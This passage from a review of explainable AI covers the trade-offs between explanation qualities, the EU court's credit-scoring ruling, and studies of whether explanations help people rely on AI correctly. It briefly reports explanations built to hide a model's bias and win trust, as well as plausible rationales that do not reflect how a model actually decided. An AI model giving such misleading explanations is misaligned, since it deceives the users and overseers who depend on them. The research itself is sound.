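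Each quality a designer adds also makes an explanation longer. A comparison, a passage from a guideline and a list of steps might each help, but people may not be able to use them all at once. Zhang and Lim's participants seemed to lose the benefit of the comparison recordings and cues when the researchers also marked moments in the recording. Hase and Bansal's composite explanations barely improved students' predictions. This is a problem of presentation, and a designer can reduce it by showing a short reason first and the rest on request. That won't help a clinician who has no time to ask for more in an emergency.

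### Familiar or exact

Some conflicts between using familiar words and being accurate come from the explanation method. For example, if an explanation omits the metal marker only because nobody put it on the list of concepts, adding it would resolve the conflict.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the network uses a pattern that has no name. The designer can label it with a familiar word that fits badly, or show examples and let people learn the pattern, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans. An explanation built from unfamiliar examples can be accurate, but it isn't relatable until someone has studied it. Nobody knows how much of a typical network's skill depends on such patterns, so it is unclear how often designers face this choice.

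### Pleasing or faithful

An explanation can be accurate and satisfy the radiologist if the network relies on the same signs as she does. If it relies on the marker instead, an accurate explanation can't satisfy her. This conflict is unavoidable but useful, because her objection alerts her to the network's reliance on the marker.

An explanation can easily please readers without being faithful to how a decision was made. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. It argues that a language model that writes a plausible rationale should be credited with writing a rationale, which can be useful in itself, but not with explaining a decision. A designer who accepted this argument could show a readable case for pneumonia separately from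 a tested statement of what changed the model's score.

A more ambitious solution is to change the network until its real reasons are ones that people would accept. In explanation-guided learning, someone marks the relevant part of each training image, and training minimises

total penalty = labelling error + λ × disagreement between the saliency map and the marked area

where λ sets how much the disagreement counts. The network can reduce this penalty by ceasing to use the marker, or just by producing maps that no longer show it.

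*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) investigated which of these happens. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to identify the garment, using 20,000 training images per dataset. In some datasets, a coloured square in the corner matched the correct answer in 50, 80 or 95% of the training images, much as the metal marker indicates a hospital. In others, the misleading clue was the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on 5,000 images in which the clue predicted the garment no better than chance.

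They knew the exact outline of every garment and used it in two main ways. To correct the map, they penalised any importance outside the outline or any mismatch between the map and the outline. To correct the image, they also trained the network on a version with everything except the garment blanked out. The table summarises the results and describes fidelity for ResNet18, the network the paper discusses in most detail.

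| Use of the outline | Largest average gain in accuracy without the clue | Importance inside the garment | Fidelity of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points higher on average | Higher in some cases, mainly for gradient-based methods |
| Correcting the image | 4.8 points | More modest gains | Often lower |

A gain of 14 points means, for example, that the garment's share of a map's total importance rose from 40% to 54%. The maps therefore looked much more sensible, but the networks performed only slightly better without the clue. Even the 1.6 points may be slightly inflated, because the main results use the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy on that same test.

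The improvement in the maps also depended on the method used to produce them. Training used a gradient map, and the gains were clearest for other gradient-based methods. They were weaker and less consistent for LIME and for methods that cover parts of the image. This may be because training partly taught the networks to produce better-looking gradients.

The researchers measured fidelity by replacing pixels in order of importance and in the opposite order, then comparing how soon the network changed its answer. When the background matched the answer in 95% of training images, correcting the image made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity unexpectedly fell for all six explanation methods.

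Something similar happened with the coloured square when Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their forms of training. The network relied less on the square and the maps shifted towards the garment, but fidelity fell. The researchers suggest that the maps had changed more than the network's use of the square had. Before this training, a map that highlighted the square could be highly faithful, because the network was using the square.

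The drop after correcting the image may also have occurred because blanking out backgrounds during training teaches a network to cope with blank pixels, and the fidelity test works by blanking pixels. But a version of the test that added random noise instead gave similar results, which counts against this explanation. The larger limitation is that the images were artificial. A garment has a clean outline, whereas the signs of heart failure may be spread over much of an X-ray, and the researchers found that blanking worked less well when the clue was a tint covering the whole image.

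The study is good evidence that a designer can't assume more plausible maps are more faithful. Plausibility and fidelity both improved in some cases, so the study doesn't show that the two must conflict.

### A trade-off between words and phrases

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports a more direct trade-off. The experiment first appeared in Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. It compared three ways of highlighting text for tasks that involve two passages, such as checking a claim against evidence. An explanation could highlight single words, pairs of words with one from each passage, or pairs of phrases. For a claim about riots in "the most populous county in the USA", a phrase explanation might link those words to "Los Angeles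 County" in the evidence.

The researchers used two language models, BERT-base and BART-base, two datasets and three methods of scoring importance, which gave 12 comparisons. They measured comprehensiveness by how often removing the highlighted words changed the model's answer, and removed the same number of words for each kind of explanation. Single words did best in seven comparisons, word pairs in five and phrase pairs in none. But in all 12, phrase pairs were a closer match than single words to the words that people had marked.

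The size of that advantage should be interpreted with care. The table shows how well the methods agree with human annotations for BERT on the fact-checking data. A score of 100 would mean that a method ranked all the words people marked ahead of the rest.

| How the explanation was chosen | Single words | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words | 58.1 | 67.0 |
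| Attention | 56.9 | 68.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.1 | 72.2 |
| At random | 63.1 | 67.5 |

Random phrase pairs did slightly better than those chosen by Shapley values and almost as well as those chosen by attention. All three methods did worse than chance when they highlighted single words. The methods' phrase pairs beat random ones in only seven of the 12 comparisons. Much of the agreement may therefore come from highlighting any phrases, rather than the right ones.

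The researchers suggest that phrases do worse on comprehensiveness because they include words that contribute nothing to the model's answer, such as "the" and "in". These words make a phrase readable but take places that more influential words could have filled. If so, this conflict comes from the choice of unit, and a designer could ease it by showing the whole phrase with the influential words in bold. Comprehensiveness is also only one measure of faithfulness. On sufficiency, which tests whether the highlighted words are enough to preserve the answer, phrase pairs did best in seven comparisons and single words in three.

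Other work in the thesis shows that faithfulness and people's approval of explanations can both improve at once. With Yuan and others, Sun used highlights to guide a model as it learned to write explanations. On three datasets, its explanations were more faithful than those of a model trained without this guidance, and people rated them slightly higher. A second system, CLUE, explains why a model is uncertain about a claim by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. Its explanations were also more faithful than those from an ordinary prompt, and people generally preferred them.

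However, CLUE has two versions, and the one that kept more strictly to the extracted phrases was more faithful but less helpful in people's judgment. Sun attributes this to the phrases being fragments that left out context people wanted. Better phrases might help both versions, so this too looks more like a fault of current methods than an unavoidable trade-off.

### What other lists include

The four qualities omit stability as well as accuracy about the model. Stability means that similar cases should get similar explanations. If two nearly identical X-rays both score 0.82 for pneumonia, but one explanation is about the lungs and the other is about the marker, a radiologist has reason to doubt the method. Each explanation could still be easy to read, relatable, tied to the patient and similar to the radiologist's own reasoning.

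The Field Guide fills both gaps later, when it discusses fidelity and stability as part of evaluation. Two of its authors, Ras and van Gerven, had already proposed a different list with Haselager in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018). The three wanted methods to have high fidelity, interpretability, generalizability and explanatory power. Generalizability is the range of networks a method works on, and explanatory power is the range of questions it can answer.

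The longest of these lists is in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023), which identifies 12 properties and uses them to review more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. The next table matches the four lists by meaning, but only approximately, because the same word can mean different things in different lists.

| What the property concerns | The four qualities | Field Guide, on evaluation | Ras, van Gerven and Haselager | Nauta and colleagues |
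|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the model | – | Fidelity | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness |
| Same explanation for the same case | – | Consistency | – | Consistency |
| Similar explanations for similar cases | – | Stability | – | Continuity |
| Ease of reading | Easily interpretable | Comprehensibility | Interpretability | Compactness, composition |
| Terms people understand | Relatable | Part of comprehensibility | Part of interpretability | Covariate complexity |
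| Relevance to the user's needs | Relatable | – | – | Context |
| Facts about the case, or past experience | Contextual information | – | – | – |
| Agreement with the user's thinking | Intermediate thinking | – | – | Coherence |
| Difference from other outcomes | – | – | – | Contrastivity |
| Statement of certainty | – | – | – | Confidence |
| User's control over the explanation | – | – | – | Controllability |
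| Range of networks or questions | – | – | Generalizability, explanatory power | – |

The four qualities all concern how an explanation relates to its reader. The Field Guide's evaluation terms mostly concern the explanation and the model, so the survey's two lists overlap little. A designer who used both would still not be required to say how certain the model is, or how pneumonia differs from heart failure.

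The original four qualities include context, in the sense of facts such as the patient's fever or the hospital that took the X-ray. No property on the longer list by Nauta and colleagues directly requires such facts. They use "context" to mean how relevant an explanation is to its user's needs, and these facts may serve those needs.

### Whether one list can serve everyone

An engineer, a radiologist and a patient might each want different properties in an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at organisations that used explanations and found that most of the explanations served engineers debugging a model rather than the people its decisions affected. For debugging, an engineer needs fidelity and stability, and gains little from an explanation that resembles a doctor's reasoning.

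Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who wanted to justify their decisions and to know what information the model lacked. According to research that Sun cites, professional fact-checkers need explanations that trace the evidence, expose gaps and clarify uncertainty. In a user study in Sun's thesis, participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on claims. They could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Only three never opened any. Many people apparently want to see the material behind a decision as well as a summary of the reasons.

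These studies are good evidence that the groups' needs differ. But they used different questions and covered different tools, and none had all the groups judge the same list of properties, so they can't show how much each group would lose if everyone used a common list.

The best argument for a common list is that it lets people compare methods. Before Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein's experiment, researchers had mostly tested highlighted words, word pairs and phrase pairs separately, and had tested the pairs mainly for faithfulness. The experiment applied the same measures to all three and revealed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement. A common list also makes omissions obvious. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers they reviewed supported their methods only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples, and only a fifth tested them with users.

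People can use a common list of properties without valuing each one equally. A report on an X-ray system, for example, could give results for all 12 of Nauta and colleagues' properties, and the hospital's engineers could look first at correctness while its doctors looked first at compactness.

The weakness of this proposal is that two developers could both report higher "faithfulness" after improving different things. Sun and colleagues trained three language models to do better on one of six measures of faithful written reasoning, then checked the other measures. Improvement on one of the tests that altered the question or the written steps usually didn't carry over to the others. Training on a test that makes the model forget a step brought more consistent gains.

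Classifications of explanation methods have a similar problem. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found several competing ways to construct them and argued that relying on any one may not be enough. He considered combining them, or replacing them with a database or a decision tree for choosing a method. The lists of properties could also be combined, as long as each entry named both the property and the test. An entry such as "comprehensiveness when the top 10% of words are removed" is clumsier than "faithfulness", but it would let two laboratories compare their results.

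### What the EU's highest court required

European judges have had to decide what an explanation must contain when its audience is the person affected by an automated decision. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. The firm gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

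A court in Vienna noted clear signs that this information was wrong. It showed that CK had very good credit, whereas the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the €10. The explanation was readable and was about her own data, but it evidently didn't describe the decision. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required.

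In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court reasoned that people have to understand a decision before they can exercise their right to contest it.

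Both the ruling and the Field Guide's list call for an explanation that is easy to understand. The ruling also requires one kind of context, since CK must be able to tell which of her personal data the firm used and how. It does not require an explanation to follow her own line of thought. Its important addition is the phrase "actually applied", which makes accuracy about the decision part of the legal standard.

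According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an authority could check it by running the assessment again with the altered data. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

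Lawyers can still disagree about how much of a model the firm must explain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points to EU guidelines on what to tell people about automated decisions, such as the categories of data, why they are relevant, and how the firm builds and uses a profile. It concludes that the guidelines focus on the procedure and leave the exact inner workings undisclosed. For a simple scorecard with a weight for each item, the procedure and the inner workings may be nearly the same. For a deep network, a firm could describe the procedure accurately and still not know that the score depended on something like the metal marker.

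The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it wouldn't normally cover a radiologist who uses a score to reach her own diagnosis. The EU's AI Act separately covers some decisions that people make using an AI system's output. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 lets a person affected by such a decision ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to certain high-risk systems when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Both rights belong to the person the decision is about, while the Field Guide's four qualities describe an explanation for "the user", who in a bank or hospital is often someone else.

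## Whether such explanations lead people to rely on the right decisions

The Field Guide's list is based on the claim that people trust a decision when its rationale has the four qualities. Even if this is true, a clear and familiar explanation could lead a radiologist to trust the network that relied on the metal marker, and so to misdiagnose the patient. A hospital needs appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

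### Trust and reliance

Suppose a network diagnoses 100 patients, each with either pneumonia or heart failure, and gets 80 right. Three radiologists use it in different ways.

| Radiologist | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the network | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Overrules only its errors | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Overrules 20 outputs at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

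All three might rate their trust in the network at six out of seven, so a questionnaire couldn't tell the first from the second. The third is more sceptical than the first but does worse, because most of the outputs she overrules were right. In general,

accuracy = share of outputs that are right × agreement + share that are wrong × recovery

Agreement is how often a person follows a model's correct output, and recovery is how often they replace a wrong output with the correct answer. An explanation that raises agreement but lowers recovery can leave accuracy unchanged, so a study needs to report both rates.

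Some evidence supports the Field Guide's claim about trust itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring this figure suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result doesn't show whether that trust was warranted.

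More trust can also lead people to rely on an AI when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its corrections when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Designers can even deliberately use explanations to win trust for a bad model. An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without revealing its biases, much like Rudin's imaginary rule about race. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for producing such explanations, and in a study these misled domain experts into trusting a problematic model. The study shows that deliberate manipulation is possible, but it did not measure how often ordinary explanation methods mislead people by accident.

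### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations used an AI much more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With such a gap, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same imbalance.

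Bansal and colleagues therefore chose material on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. For the beer reviews, the experiment worked like this:

1. Participants read a review and saw whether the AI considered it positive or negative, along with its confidence.
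2. Some saw nothing more. Others also saw highlights on the words that supported the AI's label, or on the words for both labels. An "adaptive" version highlighted both only when the AI's confidence was below 89.2%.
3. Participants chose a label and immediately learned whether they were right. They earned a bonus for an accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the AI.

People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its label. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved the results significantly. On the reviews, explanations written by a human expert helped no more than the AI's highlights.

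Explaining only the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people became less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. This is strong evidence against assuming that an explanation improves decisions. But the comparison was demanding, since a confidence score already gives people some idea of when to doubt the AI.

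### Fraud analysts at work

Most participants in these experiments are online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) instead tested professional fraud analysts on real transactions, using a model the analysts' client already used. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with an explanation as well, from LIME or one of two similar methods.

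The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A study that had compared only the score with and without explanations would have reported a benefit from explanations, although the analysts were more accurate without the model.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new transactions and more realistic conditions. Jesus and colleagues had made half of the transactions fraudulent, whereas the real rate was 15%. The new version also let analysts refer a difficult case to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and measured lost money rather than accuracy:

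regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

Suppose an analyst's legitimate orders are worth $4,000 and a missed fraud costs the shop twice the order's price. Missing a $20 fraud gives a regret of 40/4,000, or 1%. Missing a $1,000 fraud gives a regret of 50%, although each is a single mistake. The actual formula also counts the future business of customers whose orders an analyst wrongly rejects.

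Under these conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved the analysts' decisions. They also included random and irrelevant explanations, which can show whether people benefit from an explanation's content or just from seeing one.

This study came closer than the others to how people use such a model, but the earlier experiment had only three analysts, and this one recruited from the same group. A few expensive orders can dominate a measure of lost money, which makes a small benefit hard to detect. The model was also a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a deep network.

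### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. It measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread between people. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52, and people who had the advice without an explanation by 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, 0.09 would mean less than one extra correct decision in 100.

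Even this figure may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. According to Haag, an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small, non-significant effect.

The advantage did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for scores showing which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the last two estimates were very uncertain. These averages also combine right and wrong AI outputs, so an average near zero could mean that explanations had no effect, or that they helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

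### Explanations from language models

Newer experiments have tested explanations in fluent prose. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. The 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

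In a second experiment with 100 people, none of the additions to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy on these puzzles. If people had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept their own, they would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best group. The researchers worked out this rule afterwards from one group's answers, so it still needs an independent test.

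The results on LSAT questions were very different. Four groups of 20 people received answers from ChatGPT-5, 60% of which were right.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
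| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown the language model's explanations had the highest agreement and the highest recovery, and appropriate reliance requires both to be high. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The result is promising but needs repeating. The groups were small, and no group answered the LSAT questions without help. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear whether the improvement in recovery was significant. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences. If the language model's explanations were longer, length could account for part of their advantage.

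Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such benefit in fact-checking. This is the user study from Sun's thesis in which most participants opened both passages of evidence. The 208 participants each saw eight verdicts, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Some read a language model's reasons for its verdict, others read its reasons for being more or less certain, and the rest read only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

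People without an explanation used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones. With reasons for the verdict, the figures were 76.1% and 39.5%, and with reasons for the uncertainty they were 71.4% and 32.1%. None of these differences between groups was significant. Explanations did reduce the share of people who opened all the evidence, from 83% to 55–57%, so they may have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

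### Which qualities the studies varied

Few of these results can be attributed to a single quality on the Field Guide's list, because most explanations differed from their alternatives in several ways.

| Study | Main difference between conditions | Closest of the four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Highlights for one label or both, from an AI or an expert | Relatable, but the amount of text highlighted also changed |
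| Jesus and colleagues | Data, score, and three explanation methods | None in particular |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations | None in particular |
| Cohen and colleagues | Probabilities, heat maps or written explanations | Several at once |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict or for the uncertainty | None, though certainty is on Nauta and colleagues' list |

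Two studies discussed earlier came closer to isolating one quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how simple a model was, and the simpler one did not help people follow its predictions when they should have. RexNet's comparisons with other voices tested relatability, but only on correct outputs. No experiment in the table varied only the facts about the case, or only how closely an explanation followed the user's own steps.

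### Persuasion or checking

These mixed results may mean that explanations mostly persuade people. That would explain why wrong advice did more harm in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, and why explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy in the visual puzzles.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had mattered. Where explanations made the AI seem more transparent, people were less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But transparency also made the AI seem more competent and led people to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with following more wrong advice. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so other differences between people could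 explain part of this pattern.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, offer the other interpretation. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An arrow pointing to a suspected fracture does this, because a radiologist can look at the bone and see whether it is broken. If the explanation is a heat map over half a lung, she still has to read the X-ray as she would without it.

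This interpretation fits the contrast between the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles. A reader can compare a written argument with the text of a question, but still has to match a description of a visual pattern to the picture. The interpretation also fits a comment from a participant in Warren and colleagues' study: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

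But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations didn't help. The results may differ because of how each study explained wrong answers. In Bansal and colleagues' study, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every incorrect option, in the same style as the explanations of correct ones. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a mistake that a careful reader notices. If so, explanations from better models could become less useful for catching errors, because their arguments for wrong answers would be more convincing. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

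The two interpretations are compatible, because people may check an explanation when checking is easy and be persuaded by it when checking is hard. If so, a readable and familiar rationale helps the radiologist only if it refers to something she can verify.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for signs of human testing left 253. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had run some form of human study.

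The figure is almost certainly too low. The second search looked in titles and abstracts for words such as "user" or "human" directly followed by words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". It did not include "study", so it would have missed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with over a thousand people, which their abstract describes as "user studies". Many of the 18,254 papers may also only apply an existing method to new data, and may not claim to make anything easier for people to understand.

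Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is a better estimate for papers that introduce new methods, since they reviewed the papers themselves. Another review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, included 229 experiments with human participants out of 26,290 records, or about 0.9%. This doesn't confirm the 0.7%, because the records are search results rather than a count of relevant papers. These counts suggest that human testing is uncommon, but they don't establish a single rate for the field.

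The narrower findings of Suh and colleagues are more reliable. Of the 237 on-topic papers that mentioned human testing, 109 had not evaluated their method with people. Of those that had, 13 didn't report the number of participants, and many just asked people whether an explanation was "explainable" or better than an obviously poor alternative.

Tests without people can't replace these studies, because no measurement of a network shows what a radiologist will do with the result. Even a study with people may not predict this if it uses a simplified task. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at predicting an AI's output did not predict how much explanations helped with the real task. Researchers still need tests without people, such as removing the marker, to establish that an explanation is accurate before they ask whether it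 helps anyone.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test the Field Guide's claim, researchers would have to vary one quality at a time. For a network that reads X-rays, they could write two versions of each part of an explanation:

- **Easily interpretable:** three findings that account for most of the score, or the same three mixed with nine that barely affect it.
- **Relatable:** "cloudy patch in one lobe", or a code for the same area of the image.
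- **Connected to context:** relevant facts from the patient's record, labelled as information the network didn't use, or equally long facts that have no bearing on the diagnosis.
- **Reflecting intermediate thinking:** findings in the order the radiologist would consider them, or in a random order.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The explanations would all have to be equally accurate about the network, or the researchers would also be testing faithfulness. Practising radiologists would diagnose X-rays from real patients whose outcomes are known, including some that the network got wrong because of the marker. Other groups would see the score alone, a random explanation, or one written by a colleague, which is the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.

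To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 wrong outputs with a given quality and 350 without it, or about 7,000 X-rays if the network is wrong 10% of the time. The same X-rays can test all four qualities, because every explanation either has or lacks each one. In practice, researchers would need more X-rays, because one radiologist's decisions tend to resemble each other. They could reduce the number by including a higher proportion of wrong outputs, as Cohen and colleagues did, but radiologists who see a network fail 40% of the time may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

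Radiologists would also rate their trust. If a quality raised their trust and led them to follow both right and wrong outputs more often, the Field Guide's claim would be correct for that quality, but hospitals would have reason to avoid it. A quality that improved recovery without reducing agreement would be worth having even if trust stayed the same.
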